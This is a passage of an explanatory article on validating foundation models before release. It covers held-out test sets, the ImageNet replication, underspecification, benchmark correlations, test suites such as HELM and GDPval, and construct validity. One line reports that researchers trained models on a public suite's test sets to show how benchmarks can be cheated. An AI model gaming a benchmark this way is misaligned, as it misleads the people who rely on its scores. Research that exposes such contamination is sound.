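# Testing and Validating Foundation Models Before Release

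## What does a held-out test set establish?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and that people then use for many purposes. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best known, and similar models exist for images and speech. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University. One of their early examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Some legislators and companies prefer the term "general-purpose model" for roughly the same thing.

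The broad training comes first and is called pre-training. The model learns from raw data, mostly without human labels, by predicting a hidden part of its input, such as the next word of a text. Someone then adapts it to a downstream task, such as sorting complaints or summarising medical notes. *A Case for Business Process-Specific Foundation Models* (2022) describes the two usual methods, fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of labelled examples. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts instructions, often with a few worked examples, into the input. Users usually interact with a system that combines the model with standing instructions, tools, filters and an interface, so a result for the model alone may not hold for the system.

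Validation means gathering evidence that a model is fit for an intended use. For most of the history of machine learning, that evidence was one number, the model's accuracy on examples its developer had kept out of training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that many groups use to measure their models. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA, tired of grand promises about artificial intelligence, made its researchers compete on concrete problems with unseen test data. Developers still report foundation models' performance largely as benchmark scores, so it matters what conclusions such a score can support.

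### The split and the sampling argument

Suppose a developer has many labelled photographs of animals and wants to train a model to name the animal in a photograph. Training the model on all of them and then counting its mistakes on the same photographs would be a useless test, because the model may have memorised them. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the standard remedy, the holdout method. The developer splits the photographs at random, typically two thirds for training and one third for testing, or 90/10 when there are plenty. The learning algorithm fits a model to the training set, and the model then names the animals in the test set. The share it gets right estimates its accuracy on new photographs.

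Most projects need a third portion. A learning algorithm has settings that it does not learn by itself, called hyperparameters, so developers train several versions and keep the best. They compare the versions on a validation set. The winner's score there is a little flattering, since the developer chose it for that very score, and the final figure therefore comes from a test set that played no part in the choice. (The name is unlucky. A validation set is a tuning tool, and a good score on it does not validate a model in the wider sense.)

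The reason the test score means anything is a sampling argument, the same one that lets a pollster question a thousand voters. Write $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for a rule that gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test error is an average over the $n$ test cases,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

and the quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)$, the average over every case the source could produce. If the test cases are independent draws from that source, each one is like a toss of a coin that lands "correct" with a fixed probability. The law of large numbers then pulls the test error towards the expected error as $n$ grows.

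The likely size of the miss is easy to calculate. Take a classifier that gets 95% of 10,000 held-out images right. Raschka's formula for an approximate 95% interval is the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} = 0.95 \pm 0.0043$$

So the interval runs from about 94.57% to 95.43%, or plus or minus 0.43 points. With only 100 images it would be ten times as wide. (Intervals for language-model benchmarks start from the same formula and bring complications of their own.)

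The argument doesn't require knowing how the model works. A network with billions of parameters that nobody understands gets the same confidence interval as a three-line rule with the same test results. I think this is the method's great strength, but it makes the conclusion depend entirely on how the test cases were obtained.

For example, the images may not be independent. Suppose the 10,000 images are ten near-identical frames from each of 1,000 video clips, and the model gets either all or none of a clip's frames right. The test then provides only 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, so the correct interval is plus or minus 1.35 points, but the score alone would not show that the images were related.

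### Wearing out a test set

Another assumption is that the model is independent of the test set. Training on the test items, known as contamination, violates this assumption outright. Reusing the test set erodes independence more gradually. If a researcher repeatedly tries changes and keeps those that raise the test score, after enough rounds some of the gains reflect quirks of those particular items. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, points out that in theory such reuse voids the guarantee altogether.

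*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the theoretical size of the gap between test scores and true performance when many models are scored on the same test set. If researchers choose $k$ models independently of the $n$ test cases, the gap can be on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they choose models adaptively, using earlier scores, it can reach $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, the gap is about 2 percentage points with independent choices and 10 with adaptive ones.

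By the late 2010s, researchers were worried about this with ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that had been computer vision's main benchmark for most of a decade. They had used the same images to accept or reject thousands of design choices.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this worry directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set the same way as the first and running existing models on it. They took new photographs from Flickr, the original source, with upload dates from a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk viewed grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed the named class, with at least ten workers viewing each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. The team then drew ten images per class, 10,000 in all,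 so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original set. They used a similar process to build a 2,000-image test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

Every model scored lower on the new test sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model with the best original ImageNet score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The 95% confidence interval for its original score was 82.5% to 83.2%, which correctly accounted for chance in sampling the test images but missed nearly all of the real uncertainty.

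Overfitting to the old test set was the obvious suspect, and the pattern of the drops counts against it. Later models had come out of more rounds of tuning, so their gains should have shrunk on fresh images. Instead the ranking barely changed and the gains grew slightly. New accuracy followed old accuracy along a line,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%,$$

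so that each point gained on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new. Recht and colleagues concede that a constant penalty from reuse, equal for all models, would escape this check. Evidence from elsewhere points the same way, though. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) went through more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform, where entrants test repeatedly against one held-out set and a second set, used once, decides the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

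The remaining explanation is the images themselves. To see how much the selection step mattered, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool, with stricter requirements for how often workers had picked each image. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched set, 3.2 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher on the images that workers picked most often. The team's own review found the labels correct in all three sets. The selection rule, which most papers would describe only in an appendix, moved the scores by about 14 points, as much as the whole spread among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom.

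Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers' ratings give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is, and the raw Flickr pool holds more hard-to-recognise images than ImageNet does. A high-scoring Flickr image is therefore more likely to be a hard-to-recognise one that scored well by chance. When 40 new workers rated each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for those in the rebuilt test set. After correcting for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

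The new images may also be more likely to have more than one valid label, and a model is marked wrong if it gives a valid label other than the listed one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that about 48% of images in the rebuilt set have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in the original. In an earlier estimate from a sample of 1,000 images, the shares were much closer, at 34.4% and 30.0%, so the size of this effect is unsettled.

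I think the corrections reflect well on the models but give us less reason to trust the measurement. A careful team following the original procedure could not reproduce the population that the original score described, because nobody had defined that population except as whatever the procedure produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how often a model errs. A ranking may be enough for tracking research progress, but somebody deciding whether to release a model usually needs the error rate.

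### The answer key and the score

A test set also needs correct labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a re-annotation of 625 ImageNet classes in which about 5% of the images fit none of the dataset's thousand labels. On a test set with that fault, an ideal classifier could score at most about 95% without matching wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) traces such errors into test sets that other researchers derived from ImageNet. Error rates can be much higher in collections of difficult images, because model failures alone can't distinguish a mislabelled image from a hard one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 32% of the 5,464 checked images in ImageNet-Hard that came from ImageNet have no correct label.

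A test result also depends on the scoring rule. The ImageNet competition counted an answer as right if the true label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this rule can give odd results. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as right, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier and the street furniture behind the dog counts as wrong. Plain accuracy has a different weakness. It counts all mistakes equally, which is a more serious problem in diagnosing cancer than in sorting personal photos.

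### Same score, different model

Even when all of this is in order, two models with the same held-out accuracy can differ a good deal once conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance.

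One of their examples is a simple epidemic model, not a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average time a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference, so many pairs of values fit equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

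For image recognition, the team trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pre-trained network, varying the seed and the way they set the starting values. They then tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs with strong artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

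| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

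The averages fall, as they usually do on unfamiliar inputs. The new finding is in the figures in brackets. The scores of copies that were practically tied on ordinary images varied roughly twenty times as much on pixelated ones, and a copy's rank on the ordinary test predicted little or nothing about its rank on the corrupted ones. These corruptions were at their highest strength, and on ObjectNet the spread for ResNet-50 only doubled, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the change in conditions.

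Ten copies of a network meant to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics also varied more in performance on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007). A parallel study of skin conditions was less clear, because sampling noise could account for the extra variation for most skin types. Copies of BERT, an early foundation model for text, scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on a sentence-similarity task, but the correlation between their judgements about professions and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

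Newer models still have this problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech language model with six different seeds. The error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. A developer who followed the usual method of choosing the model with the best held-out score would have released the one that did worst on Common Voice.

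### The conditions

For a held-out score to say how often a model will be right in use, six conditions have to hold, at least approximately:

1. The model has one defined task, with a settled kind of input and a settled kind of answer.
2. There is a known population of cases, and the cases the model meets in use come from it.
3. The test cases are independent draws from that population, in sufficient number for the precision the decision needs.
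4. Each test case has a right answer that competent people agree on, and the answer key contains it.
5. The metric matches the purpose, so that a better score means a model better suited to the intended use.
6. The model has not trained on the test set, and its developers have not reused the test set until the model is fitted to it.

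## Why is testing harder when one model serves many tasks?

A network that screens for diabetic eye disease can come fairly close to meeting those six conditions. It takes one kind of photograph and returns one of a few grades, and a hospital can draw test cases at random from its own patients. Each of the six conditions is harder to meet for a foundation model. Most of the difficulty comes from the first, because nobody knows at release what the tasks will be.

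### What goes wrong with each condition

A foundation model has no single defined task, and companies and users choose its tasks after it is built. Testers also can't list all of its skills in advance. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Researchers identified this ability in GPT-3 by experimenting with the model directly, and a test of a familiar task probably wouldn't have revealed it.

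Without a specific task, testers have no defined population of inputs to sample. The hospital can sample last year's photographs, but nobody can sample requests to a model that hasn't been released. Logs from an older model help, but they record what people thought was worth asking that model, and people may bring harder work to a better one.

Some of the model's input will also come from people the developer doesn't know. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, point out that prompts, outside tools and retrieved documents all change what a model can do after training, which blurs the line between development and deployment. For example, OpenAI tested how often GPT-6 Astra causes unintended outcomes while operating a computer. It ran the model in a generic scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools,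 without the protections that its own products normally add. The model did better with the default protections on, and a company with its own scaffold could get a third result. Results also depend on computing time. OpenAI reports that the same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, which is weak evidence of how it would perform for a customer who will pay for only five minutes.

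Test authors therefore use the items they can get, such as exam papers, puzzle collections and bug reports from public software projects. Even a large number of these items are not independent draws from the model's future use. The formula for a confidence interval around a held-out score still works, but the interval applies only to the model's score on further items from the same collection.

Open-ended tasks also lack an answer key. A medical note has many good summaries, and a dangerous one may differ from a good one only by leaving out an allergy. Somebody has to judge each summary, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that judging is itself a language task, open to the same failures as writing the answer. Using models as graders doesn't solve this, since different models may not measure the same thing. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models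 score the same texts, then applied principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. If the seven had been measuring one thing with a little noise, that component would have captured nearly all of the variation. On average it captured 60%, and reaching 90% took five of the seven components.

Mathematics problems with a numerical answer and programs that must pass set tests still have answer keys, which is one reason they are prominent in benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of tests at the research group Epoch AI, lists the preference for easily graded tasks as one cause of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work.

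When models serve many tasks, no single metric can rank them for every task. For example, a tutoring program should often hold back an answer that a search assistant should give immediately.

Finally, developers of a small classifier can simply keep the test set out of the training set, but a foundation model is pre-trained on a large part of the public web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. To exclude them, the developer would have to search all of that data for copies, paraphrases and translations. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows an extreme case, in which its researchers built models to cheat on a public benchmark suite by training them on the suite's test sets.

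### One flaw, many products

Unlike a flaw in an ordinary classifier, which affects one product, a flaw in a foundation model can affect everything people build on it. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, describe how this happens when a company keeps the pre-trained model fixed and trains only a small final layer for its own task. If the model's internal description of some input is unreliable, more labelled data for the final layer may not help.

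Suppose 200 companies each train their own model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a certain serious flaw. On average, two companies will have the flaw, and the chance that all 200 will is practically zero. Now suppose all 200 build on one foundation model with the same 1% chance, ignoring for simplicity that fine-tuning can remove or add flaws. The expected number of affected companies is still two, but either none of them has the flaw or all of them do. Thorough testing of the shared model is therefore very valuable, even though the testers can't know how it will be used.

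### Testing the model or testing the product

Bommasani and colleagues' Stanford report distinguishes two kinds of test. Intrinsic evaluation measures the foundation model apart from any particular task. Extrinsic evaluation measures a model adapted to a task, so the result depends on both the foundation model and the adaptation.

The oldest intrinsic measure for a language model is how well it predicts held-out text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ words is

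$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Perplexity satisfies most of the six conditions because predicting the next word is one defined task with a known answer. But it can't be used to compare models with different training objectives, and it matters to users only to the extent that models that predict better also do users' tasks better. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* predicts that this link will weaken as tests cover more varied abilities and qualities other than accuracy.

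Extrinsic tests are closer to what users care about, but their results depend on both the model and how it was adapted. If one team fine-tunes model A on 10,000 labelled contracts, another gives model B five examples in a prompt, and A scores higher, the difference may come from the model or from the 10,000 contracts. The Stanford report therefore recommends that testers record the resources that went into adaptation, including the level of access the method required and any data used to choose that method. Fine-tuning, for instance, needs access to the model's inner workings, while prompting only involves sending it text. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) likewise recommends evaluating the foundation model and the adapted model separately.

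One way to test a model that serves many tasks is to adapt it to many of them and treat its overall performance as a property of the shared base model. Most published test suites work roughly like this. Another way is to measure properties such as grammatical knowledge or social bias directly, sometimes with tests borrowed from psychology. Intrinsic evaluation of this kind still depends on extrinsic evaluation, because direct measures need evidence that they predict performance on actual tasks.

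Papers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, counts a coding benchmark as intrinsic and uses "extrinsic" only for effects in a real workplace, such as fewer customer complaints that need a supervisor.

### Counting the combinations

The obvious response to an unknown task is to test everything. A small calculation shows what that would cost. For one task, the number of independent test items that gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, in the worst case of 50% accuracy, is

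$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.$$

Testing a single-task classifier takes only those 384 items. If 40 tasks, 25 languages, 4 prompt styles and 3 tool settings cover the uses of a general model, there are 40 × 25 × 4 × 3 = 12,000 combinations, and testing each with 384 items takes about 4.6 million items. At one minute per answer, a person would need 76,800 hours, or about 38 working years, to grade them all, and would have to repeat the work for the next version of the model. Forty tasks is a modest list, and the count leaves out long conversations and users who try to make the model misbehave.

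A tester who wants only the average over all 12,000 combinations can estimate it to within 5 points from a random sample of only 384 items drawn from the whole collection. But the average must be weighted by how often each combination will occur in use, which is unknown. The average can also hide serious failures. A model that is right 95% of the time in 11,400 combinations and 20% of the time in the other 600 averages about 91% when all count equally. Only about 19 of the 384 sampled items would come from those 600 combinations, and they would be scattered over different tasks and languages.

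### How far one score predicts another

A model's results on one of the 4.6 million combinations can help predict its results on others, for example from French law to Spanish law. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

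Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this regularity into a formula. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model $m$ one capability number $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The team fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score about 83% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 93%. Epoch AI now publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index into an expected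 score.

With only one number per model, the formula fits benchmark scores surprisingly well. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. That is still too imprecise for many release decisions. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.71 leaves a typical error of about 11 points and a 95% margin of about 22. Forecasts for an untested benchmark should be worse, because the capability numbers come from the same scores that the formula is fitting.

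Other researchers have measured the common component directly with principal component analysis. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) borrowed the approach from human intelligence testing, where one general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) applied it to cybersecurity tasks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to a broad collection of recent benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) applied it to results within single benchmarks.

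| Source | Scores analysed | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 23 cybersecurity tasks, 10 models | 95% |
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |
| Krakauer | 4 benchmarks, 8 models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% |
| Krakauer | The same 4 benchmarks, 4 models from September 2024 onwards | 64% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
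| *BenchScope* | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 50.5% |
| *BenchScope* | BigCodeBench (writing programs) | 16.5% |

The range is wide partly because the figure depends on which models are included. A collection ranging from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations between almost any pair of tests, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often little more than a proxy for model size. When he modelled the effect of size separately, his capability estimates predicted held-out benchmarks better than an earlier method had. The fall from 92% to 64% in Krakauer's analysis coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. This is consistent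 with growing specialisation, but four models are too few to confirm it.

Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one.

The differences between models that the general factor doesn't explain often reflect what each company worked on. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's analysis found a similar pattern in a small second component, which favoured tasks in which a model acts on a computer over vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

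Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, with very different consequences for testing. One deep ability may underlie all the scores, in which case a model that improves at mathematics and coding also improves at work nobody has tested. Or there may be many separate abilities, which rise together because rich companies train for all of them at once. Good scores on popular tasks would then be poor evidence about unusual tasks that no developer has trained for, which are the tasks where a prediction is most useful. Benchmark scores alone look much the same under either explanation, though Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities.

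A high score on a general index does not guarantee that a model will do well on every kind of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version of the index built from software engineering benchmarks, Fable led by 167 to 164. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

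### Suites that choose what to cover

Nobody can test every combination, so anyone designing a broad test has to choose what to cover. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) aimed to make that choice visible by first mapping the possible tests and then marking which parts of the map it had covered. Each scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news in English. The first version had 16 core scenarios, covering six kinds of task that users would recognise, and seven categories of metric, including accuracy. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric category.

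HELM's 16 core scenarios cover a tiny part of the space counted above. Its lasting contribution is that readers can see the gaps, which a single leaderboard score hides. The HELM paper describes a "living benchmark" whose selection of scenarios is expected to change. The full suite has 42 scenarios, including those outside the core. A lighter version, HELM-lite, cuts the cost by using ten, in areas such as medicine, law, translation and mathematics.

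Many newer test suites are based on paid work instead of the traditional tasks of language research. In OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, judges compared the work of models and human professionals on 220 tasks without knowing which was which (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). Comparing a model's work with a professional's makes it possible to evaluate tasks that have no answer key, but each judgement requires expert labour.

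The chosen occupations then stand in for the unknown population. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and another suite, Agents' Last Exam, for picking fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that AI's effects will be very uneven, so their own suite, GDPx, drops government and real estate, among others, and concentrates on 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design, biology and finance. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but a government department that wants to use one would be better served by the kind of selection they criticise.

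Spreading a test across many fields also makes the score for each field less precise. GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field if they are evenly spread. With pass-or-fail scoring, the 95% confidence interval for a single field would be up to plus or minus 22 points.

Testers working within one field can at least rank situations by importance. Xian and colleagues looked at over 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no tests of robustness, or how well performance holds up when the data change. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3%, was steady performance across several datasets, which is hard to interpret when nobody knows how the datasets are related. Only 9.8% had tests on data from external sites. The team proposes that developers list the likely and important changes for each task, such as typing errors or common scanner faults, and test those first.

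### Estimating reliability before the task is known

Park and colleagues take a different approach that needs no downstream task. They assess how far a pre-trained model can be trusted on a single input, such as a photograph. Their method applies to embedding models, which turn an input into a list of numbers called a representation. A later user trains a small final layer to turn these numbers into an answer. The team calls a representation reliable if final layers for many different tasks would, on average, give accurate results from it.

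Park and colleagues prove that training several models and checking whether they assign similar numbers to the same photograph can fail completely as a test. Two models may arrange all their images in the same pattern, but with one pattern rotated. Their numbers then differ greatly, yet their final layers can adjust for the rotation and give identical answers.

The neighbours of a point survive rotation, so the method compares those:

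1. Train ten models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random seed.
2. Pick 5,000 reference images at random from the pre-training data.
3. Pass the test photograph and the reference images through each model, and list the 100 reference images whose representations lie closest to the photograph's.
4. For each pair of models, divide the number of images that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. Two lists that share 60 images score 60/140, or 0.43.
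5. Combine the scores for all pairs into one number, the photograph's neighbourhood consistency.

One model might place a photograph of a fox among dogs, while another places it among cats. The two lists of neighbours then have little in common, so the score is low. A measure that checks only the distance to the nearest reference image would miss the problem, because the fox has a close neighbour in both models.

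There is a theorem behind this. Suppose one reference image stays within distance $\epsilon$ of the photograph in every model. Let $\sigma_r^2$ be the variance of the models' downstream predictions for the reference image, and let $L$ limit how fast a final layer's output can change as its input moves. The variance of the predictions for the photograph is then at most

$$\left(\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon + \sigma_r\right)^2.$$

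So if the models agree about a close neighbour of the photograph, they must nearly agree about the photograph too. Without the tasks, nobody can tell which reference images are dependable, so the algorithm counts shared neighbours. The more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is dependable.

To check the method, the team built the downstream tasks afterwards. They trained final layers to distinguish every pair of classes in two image collections, giving 45 tasks for CIFAR-10 and 4,950 for CIFAR-100. They then compared the ranking of test images by neighbourhood consistency with the ranking by actual downstream performance, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. When pre-training and tasks used the same collection, $\tau$ ranged from 0.17 to 0.42, and the method beat all three rival measures in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ignoring ties,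 a $\tau$ of 0.42 means that the two rankings agree on about 71% of pairs of images, compared with 50% for guessing. When the tasks used a different collection from the pre-training, $\tau$ fell to between 0.01 and 0.26, and simply measuring the length of the representation did about as well. The method's advantage is that its correlation was positive in every setting, while the rivals' was sometimes negative, which would lead a user to trust the wrong images.

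MIT's *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* (2024) reported the expense of training ten large models as a limitation. A later version of the method trains only one and makes the other nine by adding small random changes to its parameters. The size of the changes is chosen to spread the scores of the pre-training images most widely. If the changes are too small, the copies all give the same neighbours, and if they are too large, the neighbours are random. On tasks from the same collection, $\tau$ was between 0.12 and 0.36.

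The theorem limits how much models disagree, not how often they are wrong. Ten models trained on the same data can all place a photograph among the same wrong neighbours and still earn a high score. In every setting, neighbourhood consistency tracked the certainty of the downstream predictions more closely than their accuracy, which fits this concern. The experiments also covered only classification with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are small image networks by current standards. Park and colleagues did not test whether agreement among neighbours predicts anything about a chatbot's answer, which is a long series of generated words, often produced with tools and instructions in between.

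## Does a benchmark score measure what people take it to measure?

A suite such as HELM shows which tests its designers chose, but not whether each test measures the ability it is named for. GSM8K, for instance, is a popular collection of grade-school math word problems. A score of 95% means that the model produced the expected number for 95% of the problems. People who hear the score will probably conclude that the model can reason about mathematics, but that conclusion needs further evidence.

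### From an ability to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain that starts with a phenomenon, such as an ability, that nobody can observe directly. The benchmark's designers pick a task that should draw on the phenomenon and a metric that turns the answers into a number, then use that number to support a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the one in the key.

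A benchmark score can depend on skills other than the one people take it to measure. GSM8K problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model that reasons soundly but multiplies badly gets a low score. The paper that introduced GSM8K gave its model a calculator for this reason. Bean and colleagues propose having models answer with a formula that the scoring program evaluates, so that scores don't depend on whether the tester supplied a calculator. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but see a problem when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

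Psychologists have faced this problem for decades because personality, like a model's abilities, cannot be observed directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability or property that people use it to measure. A reasoning benchmark has low construct validity if models can pass it by reciting memorised answers.

Content validity is one part of this question. It is the degree to which the test items cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon being measured. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A benchmark made of AIME problems therefore leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, which Bean and colleagues identify as a weakness of language models.

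Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance. A benchmark of medical exam questions has predictive validity if models with higher scores later make fewer mistakes with patients' records.

External validity is the degree to which test results carry over to real conditions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a customer-facing application. If testers ask the model tidy single questions but customers write long, confused messages, the test result may not carry over. A test can have predictive validity without external validity. For example, scores on abstract puzzles might rank models correctly for office work even though the error rate on puzzles does not indicate the error rate in an office.

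A valid test should also rank models more like tests of the same ability than like tests of other abilities. Current benchmarks do poorly by this standard. In Epoch AI's comparison, rankings from benchmarks in the same category agreed only somewhat more closely than rankings from benchmarks in different categories. A benchmark labelled "reasoning" may therefore separate strong models from weak ones very well but provide little evidence about reasoning in particular.

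### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully benchmark authors build this chain. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. They then used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow the set to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

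One expert then answered a fixed list of questions about each article. To check how far the answers depended on the expert, two reviewers each answered the questions for a random sample of 46 articles. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time.

| Part of the chain | Finding | Share |
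|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Article defines what it measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Phenomenon | Definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions |
| Task | Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of benchmarks |
| Task | Only artificial, constructed tasks | 28.5% |
| Task | Some items reused from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Task | Some items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
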